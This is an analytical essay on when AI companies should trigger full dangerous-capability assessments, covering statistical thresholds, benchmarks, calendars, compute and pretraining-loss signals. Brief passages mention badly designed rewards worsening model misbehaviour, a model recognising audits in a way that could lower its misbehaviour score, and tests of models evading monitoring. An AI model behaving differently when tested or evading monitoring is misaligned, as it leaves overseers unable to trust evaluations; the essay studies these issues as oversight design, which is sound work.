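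1. Firing costs F if nothing has changed, and staying silent costs M if there was a jump. The company should fire when M times the probability of a jump, given the test result, exceeds F times the probability of no change.
2. In other words, it should fire when the odds of a jump exceed F/M.
3. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before the test, p/(1 − p), multiplied by how many times likelier the result is after a jump than after no change. For two bell curves of equal width, this factor is e^((xD − D²/2)/s²).
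4. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the rule.

Fire if x > D/2 + (s²/D) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

The first term is the midpoint between no change and a jump. The second term raises the threshold when jumps are rare or false alarms are harmful, and lowers it when misses are harmful. The table shows three cases, each with a 10% chance that a 10-point jump has happened.

| Standard error | Cost of a miss | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
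|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 false alarms | 0.7 points | 44% | 3% | About 1 in 5 |
| 5 points | 1 false alarm | 10.5 points | 2% | 54% | About 3 in 4 |
| 2.5 points | 50 false alarms | 3.9 points | 6% | Under 1% | About 2 in 3 |

A standard error of 5 points matches the made-up case, with 200 separate questions per model and scores near 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should run a full assessment whenever the chance of a jump is above about 2%. That justifies a threshold as low as 0.7 points, even though almost any measured improvement passes it. The chance of a jump was 10% before the test, and a measured rise of 2 points only lowers it to about 3%, which is still above 2%.

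A noisy trigger achieves little. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the 0.7-point rule has an average cost of 0.56F per model. Assessing every model would cost 0.90F, because nine in ten assessments would be unnecessary. The 10% rule, which fires at 5 points in the made-up case, costs 0.94F, so the company would do slightly better to assess every model. Halving the standard error cuts the cost of the best rule to 0.09F, but it takes 800 separate questions per model, or 400 in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5.

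### When nobody knows the costs

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that capability thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm. It suggests a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but leaves important quantities uncertain, and it lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological weapons attack. Any figure for M is therefore partly a guess.

Refusing to guess doesn't avoid the problem. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, points out that everyone who sets a medical threshold trades misses against false alarms, often without stating the trade-off or even being aware of it. The same is true of a capability trigger, and anyone can work backwards from the threshold to the costs it implies:

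M/F = [(1 − p)/p] × e^((D/2 − x)D/s²), where x is the threshold

On the 200-question test, a 5-point threshold is the best rule only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A 20% rule, which fires at 10 points, is best only if a miss is 1.2 times as bad. A company that uses the 20% rule would have trouble justifying it while describing missed capabilities as catastrophic, unless it thinks jumps are much rarer than one in ten.

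Better measurement makes the best threshold depend less on the company's guess about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the company is unsure whether a miss is 20 or 100 times as bad, the best threshold could be anywhere from 3.0 to −1.0 points when the standard error is 5. Halving the standard error to 2.5 shrinks the width of that range from 4 points to 1. The standard error has to include the effects of changed test conditions.

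Real improvements can also have sizes other than zero and D. A simple solution is to set D to the smallest jump that matters, since the rule will miss larger jumps even less often.

### Base rates

The base rate, meaning the chance of a jump as estimated before testing, can change the threshold as much as the costs do. Suppose the standard error is 5 points and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. For a minor update with a 1% chance of a 10-point jump, the threshold is 6.7 points. For a new model family with a 50% chance of the same jump, the threshold is −4.8 points. The company would then have to assess the new model even if it scored 4 points lower than the old one, so it might as well skip the screening test.

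Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV blood tests for screening donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The estimated number of infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If false alarms and misses had the same costs in both groups, the strength of evidence required for a positive result should have differed by a factor of about 3,000.

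When a condition is rare, most positive results are false alarms, even with good tests. Among company employees with an infection rate of about 0.3%, those who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

A trigger can be well chosen even if most of its alarms are false. In the first row of the table, four alarms in five are false, yet no other threshold would cost less. The company should tell its assessors to expect this, or they may conclude after four fruitless assessments that the trigger is broken.

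### Whether misses should count for more

Most writers on AI safety think misses are worse than false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may "err on the side of over-including models", because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than extra testing.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this into statistical advice for uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools. They want such studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science:

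- Researchers should plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, for instance a fivefold improvement in performance.
- When a study tests several hypotheses, corrections for multiple tests should be lenient, because strict ones can hide real risks. Reports should give results with and without the correction.
- A result that is not statistically significant shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Researchers should instead use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen beforehand.

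The 95% power requirement is moderate. Researchers often accept a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. Raising power to 95% lowers the miss rate to 5%, which takes 75% more data but still treats the two errors as equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm and one model in ten makes the jump, a test with that much data should instead use a threshold that gives 13% false alarms and 1.5% misses.

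The first argument against very sensitive triggers is that false alarms use up assessors' time. A company that screens ten models a year with the 0.7-point rule would start about five full assessments, only one of them for a real jump. Anthropic hoped to finish each of its assessments in about a month, so false alarms could take up four months a year. Outside experts are even scarcer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models, which can make their work less rigorous. More alarms would leave them even less time for each assessment.

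Delays can also be expensive, but a company can shorten them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who install safeguards in advance and continue testing while a small group of users has access. A false alarm then causes a shorter delay and costs less, which justifies a lower threshold.

The most serious objection is that people learn to ignore frequent alarms. Swets and colleagues report that officials wondered whether one real alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly to cockpit warnings. The US aviation regulator once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers.

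Frequent false alarms could turn an AI company's full assessments into a formality. The 0.7-point rule fires for 97% of 10-point jumps, and a 5-point rule for 84%. If false alarms under the 0.7-point rule make assessors overlook more than about 13% of the real jumps sent to them, the 5-point rule catches more. The formula omits this effect because it treats M and F as fixed, but each false alarm may make the next miss more likely. No one seems to have measured the effect among AI assessors, so the 13% is only a break-even point.

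### A sensitive screen and a second test

A company can avoid much of this conflict by adding a second test between the trigger and the full assessment. Suppose it screens 100 models with the 0.7-point rule, and ten of them have really jumped by 10 points. The screen fires for nearly all of those ten and for 40 of the other 90. Without a second test, the company would have to run about 50 full assessments.

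It could instead give those 50 models a longer test with new questions and a standard error of 2.5 points. With a 20% chance of a real jump among these models, the formula now gives a threshold of 3.4 points. About three of the 40 unchanged models exceed it, as do nearly all of the 10 that really jumped. The number of full assessments drops from 50 to 13, of which about three quarters are justified, while the overall miss rate rises only from 3.2% to 3.6%.

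The second test must use new questions, or a model that scored high by luck the first time may do so again. A longer second test can't recover jumps that the screen missed or correct for weak elicitation that affects both tests.

If the second test costs much less than a full assessment, the company can make the screen more sensitive, because a false alarm leads only to the second test. If it costs a tenth as much, the best screening threshold is about −5 points and the screen flags 84% of unchanged models, so the company should probably drop the screen and give every model the longer second test.

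Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for uplift studies, which can take months. They would use earlier studies to fit a regression that predicts uplift from ordinary benchmark scores. Developers would then run new human trials both as spot checks and whenever predicted uplift passes a set level. The regression is quick to apply, but it has to extrapolate when a new model's abilities differ from those of the models in the earlier trials.

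### Firing unless the test rules out a jump

All the rules so far require some evidence of a jump before they fire. A company could instead carry out a full assessment unless the test shows that any improvement is smaller than a chosen margin.

With a margin of 5 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level clears the new model only if x + 1.645s is below 5. On 200 separate questions and a baseline of 50%, the new model must therefore score at least 3.2 points lower than the old one. An unchanged model does this 26% of the time, so the rule fires for the other 74%. It misses only 0.4% of 10-point jumps. By the formula, this rule would have the lowest expected cost if a miss cost about 240 times as much as a false alarm.

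Pairing lowers the false-alarm rate, but only to 59% if the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, as in one version of the made-up case. Without pairing, the company needs 1,240 questions to clear an unchanged model 80% of the time, the same number it needs to detect a 5-point gain with 80% power. New models are usually at least slightly better than old ones, which makes them harder to clear. If the true gain is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the margin, and the company needs about 3,400 questions.

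The strongest argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it gives companies a reason to measure carefully. If a rule fires only when the rise in score is statistically significant, the measured rise must be at least 8.2 points on a 200-question test and 16.4 points on a 50-question test, so a company that wants to avoid assessments can use a smaller test. With the burden reversed, a 50-question test would clear a model only if it scored at least 11.4 points lower than its predecessor.

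*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tabulates how many questions are needed to show that two models are equivalent. Compressed models are cheaper versions that should perform like the originals. With a margin of 2 points, a typical comparison on MMLU needs 2,164 paired questions, and a margin of 1 point needs four times as many. Models from different generations probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so a trigger would need more questions.

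Singh gives these figures for 80% power in a two-sided test, which must rule out both a rise and a fall, but the paper uses the formula for a one-sided test. With the same number of questions, a two-sided test of two truly equal models rules out both only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions.

A trigger needs only the one-sided test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated comparisons between AI and human graders. The one-sided test passed 98% of the AI graders that were better than the humans, while the two-sided test passed 3%. A two-sided trigger would likewise send models that had clearly become weaker for full assessment.

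The US drug regulator, the FDA, has tried a reversed burden of proof on a large scale. From 2008, it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a serious increase in heart risk. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk relative to the comparison group had to be below 1.8 before approval, and eventually below 1.3. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted 17 trials, completed or under way, with more than 140,000 participants.

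By October 2018, eight trials had finished without finding excess risk, and an advisory panel voted only 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*. In 2020, the FDA proposed dropping it for new drugs as a group.

The trials did produce some useful findings. One found more hospital admissions for heart failure. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) describes several others that showed unexpected benefits for the heart and kidneys. Full assessments of AI models may also turn up things nobody was looking for. But if real dangers are rare, a reversed burden of proof mostly provides reassurance, and a company or regulator has to decide how long to keep paying for it.

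### Any of ten benchmarks, or all of them

Companies rarely rely on one benchmark. Suppose a company uses ten, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a jump of a given size. The trigger could fire if any benchmark passes its threshold, or only if all ten do. If the benchmarks' errors are independent, the "any" rule has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the "all" rule detects a jump of that size on every benchmark only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time.

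| Rule | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Misses, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Any of ten | 40% | Under 0.1% | 25% | 1% |
| All of ten | Almost none | 89% | Under 0.1% | 62% |

Errors are correlated when something affects several tests at once, such as a new scaffold or a shared token limit. This correlation makes ten benchmarks behave more like one, so both rules become less extreme. With a correlation of 1, all three rows of the table would be the same.

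The choice between the "any" and "all" rules matters most when a jump is narrow. If a model has improved greatly at virology and at nothing else, only one of the ten benchmarks may show it. With independent errors, the "any" rule would miss this jump 13% of the time, and the "all" rule would miss it almost always. The "all" rule also stops working if a single benchmark is saturated, so a company could disable the trigger by leaving one old test in the set.

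The usual way to reduce the false alarms of an "any" rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten benchmarks, each would get a rate of 0.5%, which would bring the combined rate back to about 5%. But the power of each benchmark's test would fall from 80% to 46%, so the rule would miss the narrow jump in virology about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for lenient corrections to avoid such misses.

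A better compromise is to average the benchmarks that measure the same ability and apply an "any" rule across different kinds of danger. If separate triggers for biology, cyberattacks and automated research each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 14%. Averaging makes each trigger more precise, but correlated errors limit the gain. If the benchmarks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

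### Checking again and again

Repeated checks, like multiple benchmarks, raise the chance of a false alarm. A company that compares an unchanged model with its baseline every month, using new questions for both and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing that chance to 5% would require raising the threshold on the 200-question test from 8.2 points to 13.1, and each check would then miss a 10-point jump 74% of the time instead of 36%.

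If each check concerns a different model, the cost-based threshold needs no such correction. The company makes a separate decision each time, so minimizing the cost of each decision also minimizes the total. The company only has to plan for the resulting number of alarms.

Evaluators who keep adding questions to a single comparison and check the result as they go face a different problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) warns that if someone watches a test's p-value continuously, the test is certain to signal a change eventually, even when nothing has changed. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference.) The paper's alternative belongs to a family of methods that stay valid however often anyone checks the result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026),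 a review of statistical practice, explains these methods as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

To compare two models, the company could start the bet with a stake of 1 and go in random order through the questions on which the models disagree. It multiplies the stake by 1.2 whenever the new model was right and by 0.8 whenever the old one was. If the models are equally capable, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore fire the trigger when the stake reaches 20, and stop testing whenever it likes, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

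When the new model in the made-up case wins 30 disagreements and loses 20, the stake reaches only 2.7. At the same win rate, the stake would take about 600 questions to reach 20. The method is much quicker for very large differences, and Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached conclusions after only 20 observations. But a stake that stays below 20 doesn't show that the models are equal. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about audits that search for a model's weaknesses, which is that passing a weak audit doesn't certify the model.

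Repeated checks also reduce the harm from misses. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model testing as a search for the highest level of danger that a system can reach. If test sensitivity is a constant r, the chance of noticing that a system has passed a danger level is 1 − e^(−rz), where z is how far past the level it is. With r at 0.1 per point, the chance is 63% at 10 points past the level and 86% at 20. A weak test therefore usually finds the danger late rather than missing it entirely, and doubling the test's sensitivity halves the average delay.

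This model has no false alarms, because it assumes that a system fails every test above its true level. It also leaves out the harm done during the delay. If a company releases an AI model's weights, finding the danger at the next check is little help. With internal models or gradual releases, the company may still find the danger in time, so M is lower and the company can accept a higher threshold.

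### Fixing the test in advance

Every calculation above assumes that the company sets the rule before it sees the scores. If it instead runs three separate 200-question tests and reports the one with the smallest rise, the miss rate for a 10-point jump with a 5-point threshold goes up from 16% to 40%. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who expect a small improvement may look harder for faults in a test that shows a large improvement.

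Small choices in scoring can change a model's score by more than the jump a trigger is meant to detect. Singh changed only the filter that picks out a model's final answer from its text, and the model's score on a school maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer who could choose the filter after the test could decide whether almost any trigger fired.

Leaving the threshold to judgement has a similar effect. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study that took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where technicians inspected them for cracks. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, because nobody had told them how much evidence they needed before reporting a crack. Assessors who must decide whether a model is "significantly more capable" have no agreed standard either.

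A company should therefore write down the following before testing the new model:

- the baseline model, and whether it will take the test again
- the questions, prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and grader
- the threshold, with the values of D, s, p and M/F behind it
- how it will combine several benchmarks, and when it will stop testing
- what it will do if part of the test breaks

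*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same advice for claims that two systems perform equally well. Before running any experiments, researchers should declare the largest gap they would still call "the same". Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one in advance. A developer could similarly publish the largest jump that its test does not rule out. In the made-up case, this is 13.2 points, the measured 5 plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers could then apply their own margin, but a trigger still needs a fixed number to determine when the company must act.

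The Frontier Model Forum says that preregistration, or recording the plan in advance, may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A company that had to keep using a broken grader would get a worse result than one free to repair it. But a company can allow repairs without giving up the plan. Singh froze the protocol before the analysis and recorded every later change as a dated amendment. A company could also require that both models take the repaired test and that whoever approves the repair not know which way it shifts the comparison.

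Publishing the plan could also help attackers, or let developers train their models on the test. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep secure registers and review the methods before data collection. Kaur adds that independent bodies should hold the test questions. The developer would then know the rule and the threshold, but could not see the questions or change the conditions after learning the score.

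## Alternatives: fixed levels, calendars, compute and training loss

A company can fix its rule in advance, keep the questions secret and still be watching the wrong signal. The case for watching jumps in scores has four premises:

1. New dangers come with large gains in capability.
2. Large gains in capability produce large changes in scores.
3. Evaluators can measure those changes well enough.
4. A full assessment of every model would cost too much.

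The main objection to the premise about large gains is that a small gain can also make a model dangerous. If a model has every skill that an attack requires except one, a successor that gains the last skill may score only slightly higher. Large gains still deserve the most attention, because they are more likely to include the missing skill. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 40 points of a capability index. A 12-point gain has a 30% chance of reaching it, and a 3-point gain has a 7.5% chance. But four successive 3-point gains have the same total chance of reaching it as one 12-point gain, so the premise supports only a rule that compares each model with the last one fully assessed.

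A model can also behave worse without becoming more capable. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that reward the model. A single badly designed reward can make misbehaviour worse, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. No capability trigger covers this danger, so companies have to test behaviour separately.

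The second premise fails if a model gains an ability that nobody thought to test. The best reply is that abilities tend to improve together. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques draw on a general intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, a large gain in an untested ability should come with higher scores on tests of other skills. This reply is weaker for narrow abilities that developers train directly.

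Measurement is the weakest premise when a company relies on one benchmark. On 200 questions, the 10% rule in the made-up case fires for about one in six models that have not improved, even under identical test conditions. A capability index does better because it combines many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), and o3, released four months later, scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be sampling error. But the interval for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, is more than twice as wide as o3's, running from 151.5 to 158.4. An index can therefore detect a few months' progress, though less reliably for some of the strongest models.

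The 10% rule can be so noisy that assessing every model would be cheaper overall, as the earlier cost calculation showed. But some companies have many models to assess. 机器之心 lists eight Claude models from April to November 2026, three of them unreleased. At a month each, full assessments would have kept one team busy the whole time. Companies can reduce the work by assessing similar models together, as Anthropic plans to do in its Risk Reports. Assessing every model is probably too expensive for a company with many internal versions, but not for one that releases two models a year.

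### Fixed levels

A fixed capability level needs no baseline, so only one score contributes sampling error. If a company sets the level at 70% on a 200-question test, the test misses a model with a true score of 75% about 5% of the time. A 5-point jump trigger misses a model whose true gain is 5 points above that threshold about 16% of the time, because both scores have sampling error.

But errors that cancel in a comparison between two models still distort a comparison with a fixed level. If the grader rejects a tenth of correct answers, the model with a true score of 75% averages 67.5%, and the company misses it about three quarters of the time. A constant elicitation gap can also keep a dangerous model below the level.

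It is also hard to say which score marks the start of danger. Anthropic describes its levels in words, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has reached them. Deciding whether a model has reached such a level can take a full assessment, so the level can't be used to decide when to run one. A company could instead trigger full assessments with a lower level on a quicker test, but once its models passed that level, nearly every later model would trigger a full assessment, however small the improvement.

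### Calendar rules

A calendar rule requires an assessment after a set time, whatever the scores. Its main error is starting the assessment too late. It can't miss a model because of bad luck, saturation or weak tools, although the assessment itself still can for those reasons.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, each cover models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. With reports six months apart, a model released just after one report's cut-off could wait seven months to be covered. The average wait would be about four months, or two and a half if reports were three months apart.

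The same delay matters more when progress is fast. In seven months, models gain about 8 index points at the old rate of 13.6 a year, but about 17 at METR's recent estimate of 29 a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. At METR's faster rate, Anthropic would have to publish a report about every 2.8 months to keep the gain between reports to what it used to be in six months.

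A short interval can also cause problems, as Anthropic found with its old three-month rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas like governance and safety culture at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that can change within days. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer held. This is better than one calendar for everything, because a conclusion about a company's management can stay accurate for much longer than one about a model's tools.

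### Training compute

Compute largely avoids the measurement problem. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was then the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. Outsiders, such as cloud providers, can verify it without learning trade secrets. Developers also have trouble evading a compute threshold, since a model trained with less compute will generally be weaker.

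Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommended using it only as a first filter to trigger notification and evaluations. At the time, a US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European AI Act set one of 10²⁵.

Compute is an attractive basis for a relative-change trigger because a company knows how much it used for each of the two models being compared. A rule that fires at a fourfold increase in compute has almost no sampling error and can't saturate. Its errors arise because compute is only loosely linked to capability.

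Better algorithms are one reason for the loose link. Heim and Koessler expected them to weaken any fixed threshold, probably gradually, and suggested that regulators might have to lower it. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithmic efficiency triples. After two such years, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Training after the main run is another reason. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out of the compute count because it usually used only about 1% as much compute as the main run, though they acknowledged that it could improve a model as much as five to 20 times more compute would. Within months, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that planned laws relied on ever-larger main training runs just as companies were turning to reasoning methods.

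Anthropic's models show how far the link had weakened by December 2026. On December 4, Kaplan stated that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN says the count includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

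A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. 机器之心 notes that important state laws in California and New York use this figure. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Two years of threefold annual efficiency gains would suggest a similar figure, but further gains would soon make that threshold out of date too.

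Compute triggers also produce false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute in its main training run as earlier models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, so a trigger set at a fourfold increase would have fired. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 5.5 points lower than o1, which came out earlier, on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

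Compute can still give a company warning before a large run begins, which no test score can do. But low training compute doesn't show that a model is safe.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen before. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then:

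loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Unlike ordinary benchmarks, loss needs no prompt, tools or grader, and a long text contains many predictions, which reduces sampling error. According to 机器之心, Pachocki's other reasons for using loss are that it saturates less easily than benchmarks, may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

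Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on November 22, 2026. Loss on a set of OpenAI's own code was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A trigger based on a doubling in the rate at which loss falls would have fired. But the capability index has not sped up nearly as much, so the sevenfold increase doesn't mean that overall capability is improving seven times as fast.

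Part of the bend could be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord fears. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

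*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months at the recent rate, or about one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate. A limit in that range would leave little time to prepare if the recent rate continued.

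Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would make them seem closer to danger. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if both companies used the same text. A company comparing its own models could avoid the problem by always using the same text and units.

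### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important for a trigger is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's article gives these figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

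| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude and OpenAI losses come from different code, so only comparisons within one company mean anything, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

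The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. With GPT-4o as the baseline, a trigger set at a 3% fall in loss would have fired for GPT-4.5 but not for o1 or o3, although both were stronger. On this evidence, a company that relied on loss alone would have missed some of the largest jumps of recent years.

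Loss and the index have moved together more closely in 2026. From Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, loss fell only 10%, from 0.250 to 0.225. The index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, a gain that would have taken more than 14 months at the old rate. A 10% threshold would therefore be far too high for loss, even when loss tracks the index.

The second drawback is that developers could easily make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how training ends or adding other training goals. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a developer who wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberately spoiling it on a known dataset would be easy. An outside evaluator could make this harder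 by choosing the text in secret.

The third drawback Kaplan raises applies more to limits on loss than to triggers. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, which could reward bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four audited models to recognise a test, which could have lowered its score. A trigger that only starts an assessment gives developers much less reason to change how they train, so one can reasonably reject a limit on loss and still use loss as an early warning.

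### Combining the signals

Kaplan's article proposes keeping training loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise calls for giving at least as much attention to monitoring and to AI's share of development work as to the usual performance measures.

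The signals become available at different times, so a company can use them in sequence:

| When | Signal | Failure it helps to cover | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute | Starting a very large run unprepared | Better algorithms |
| After pretraining | Loss | Tests that are saturated or leave out new abilities | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| After all training | Jump from the last fully assessed model | Low compute or loss hiding a real gain | Narrow gains and weak elicitation |
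| After all training | Fixed level on a dangerous task | A small step that reaches the level | Dangers without a test |
| Every three months | Full assessment | Models that the other signals wrongly cleared | Harm before the next date |

Scores and calendars complement each other best, because luck on a test doesn't affect the date. Suppose a jump trigger misses 16% of large jumps, and a calendar rule catches those after four months on average. Ignoring testing time, the average delay is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 months, or less than three weeks, compared with four months for the calendar alone. Without the calendar, the company might never assess the missed models.

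Adding a fixed level helps less, because weak elicitation can lower the scores for both rules. The company should use at least some different tests and scaffolds for each rule. Weak elicitation doesn't affect compute or training loss, but neither is a reason to dismiss a large jump in scores.

If every signal could start a full assessment by itself, false alarms would add up, as they do when any of ten benchmarks can set off the trigger. When compute rises or training loss falls, the company should instead reserve assessors and prepare harder tests. When scores jump, it should run a longer test with new questions. It should run a full assessment if the jump is confirmed or when the calendar date arrives.

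Internal models need another rule, because a company can use them before any report appears. Kaplan's article suggests waiting some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of staff. The delay would apply to every such model, so evaluators could look for problems even when no other trigger had been met.
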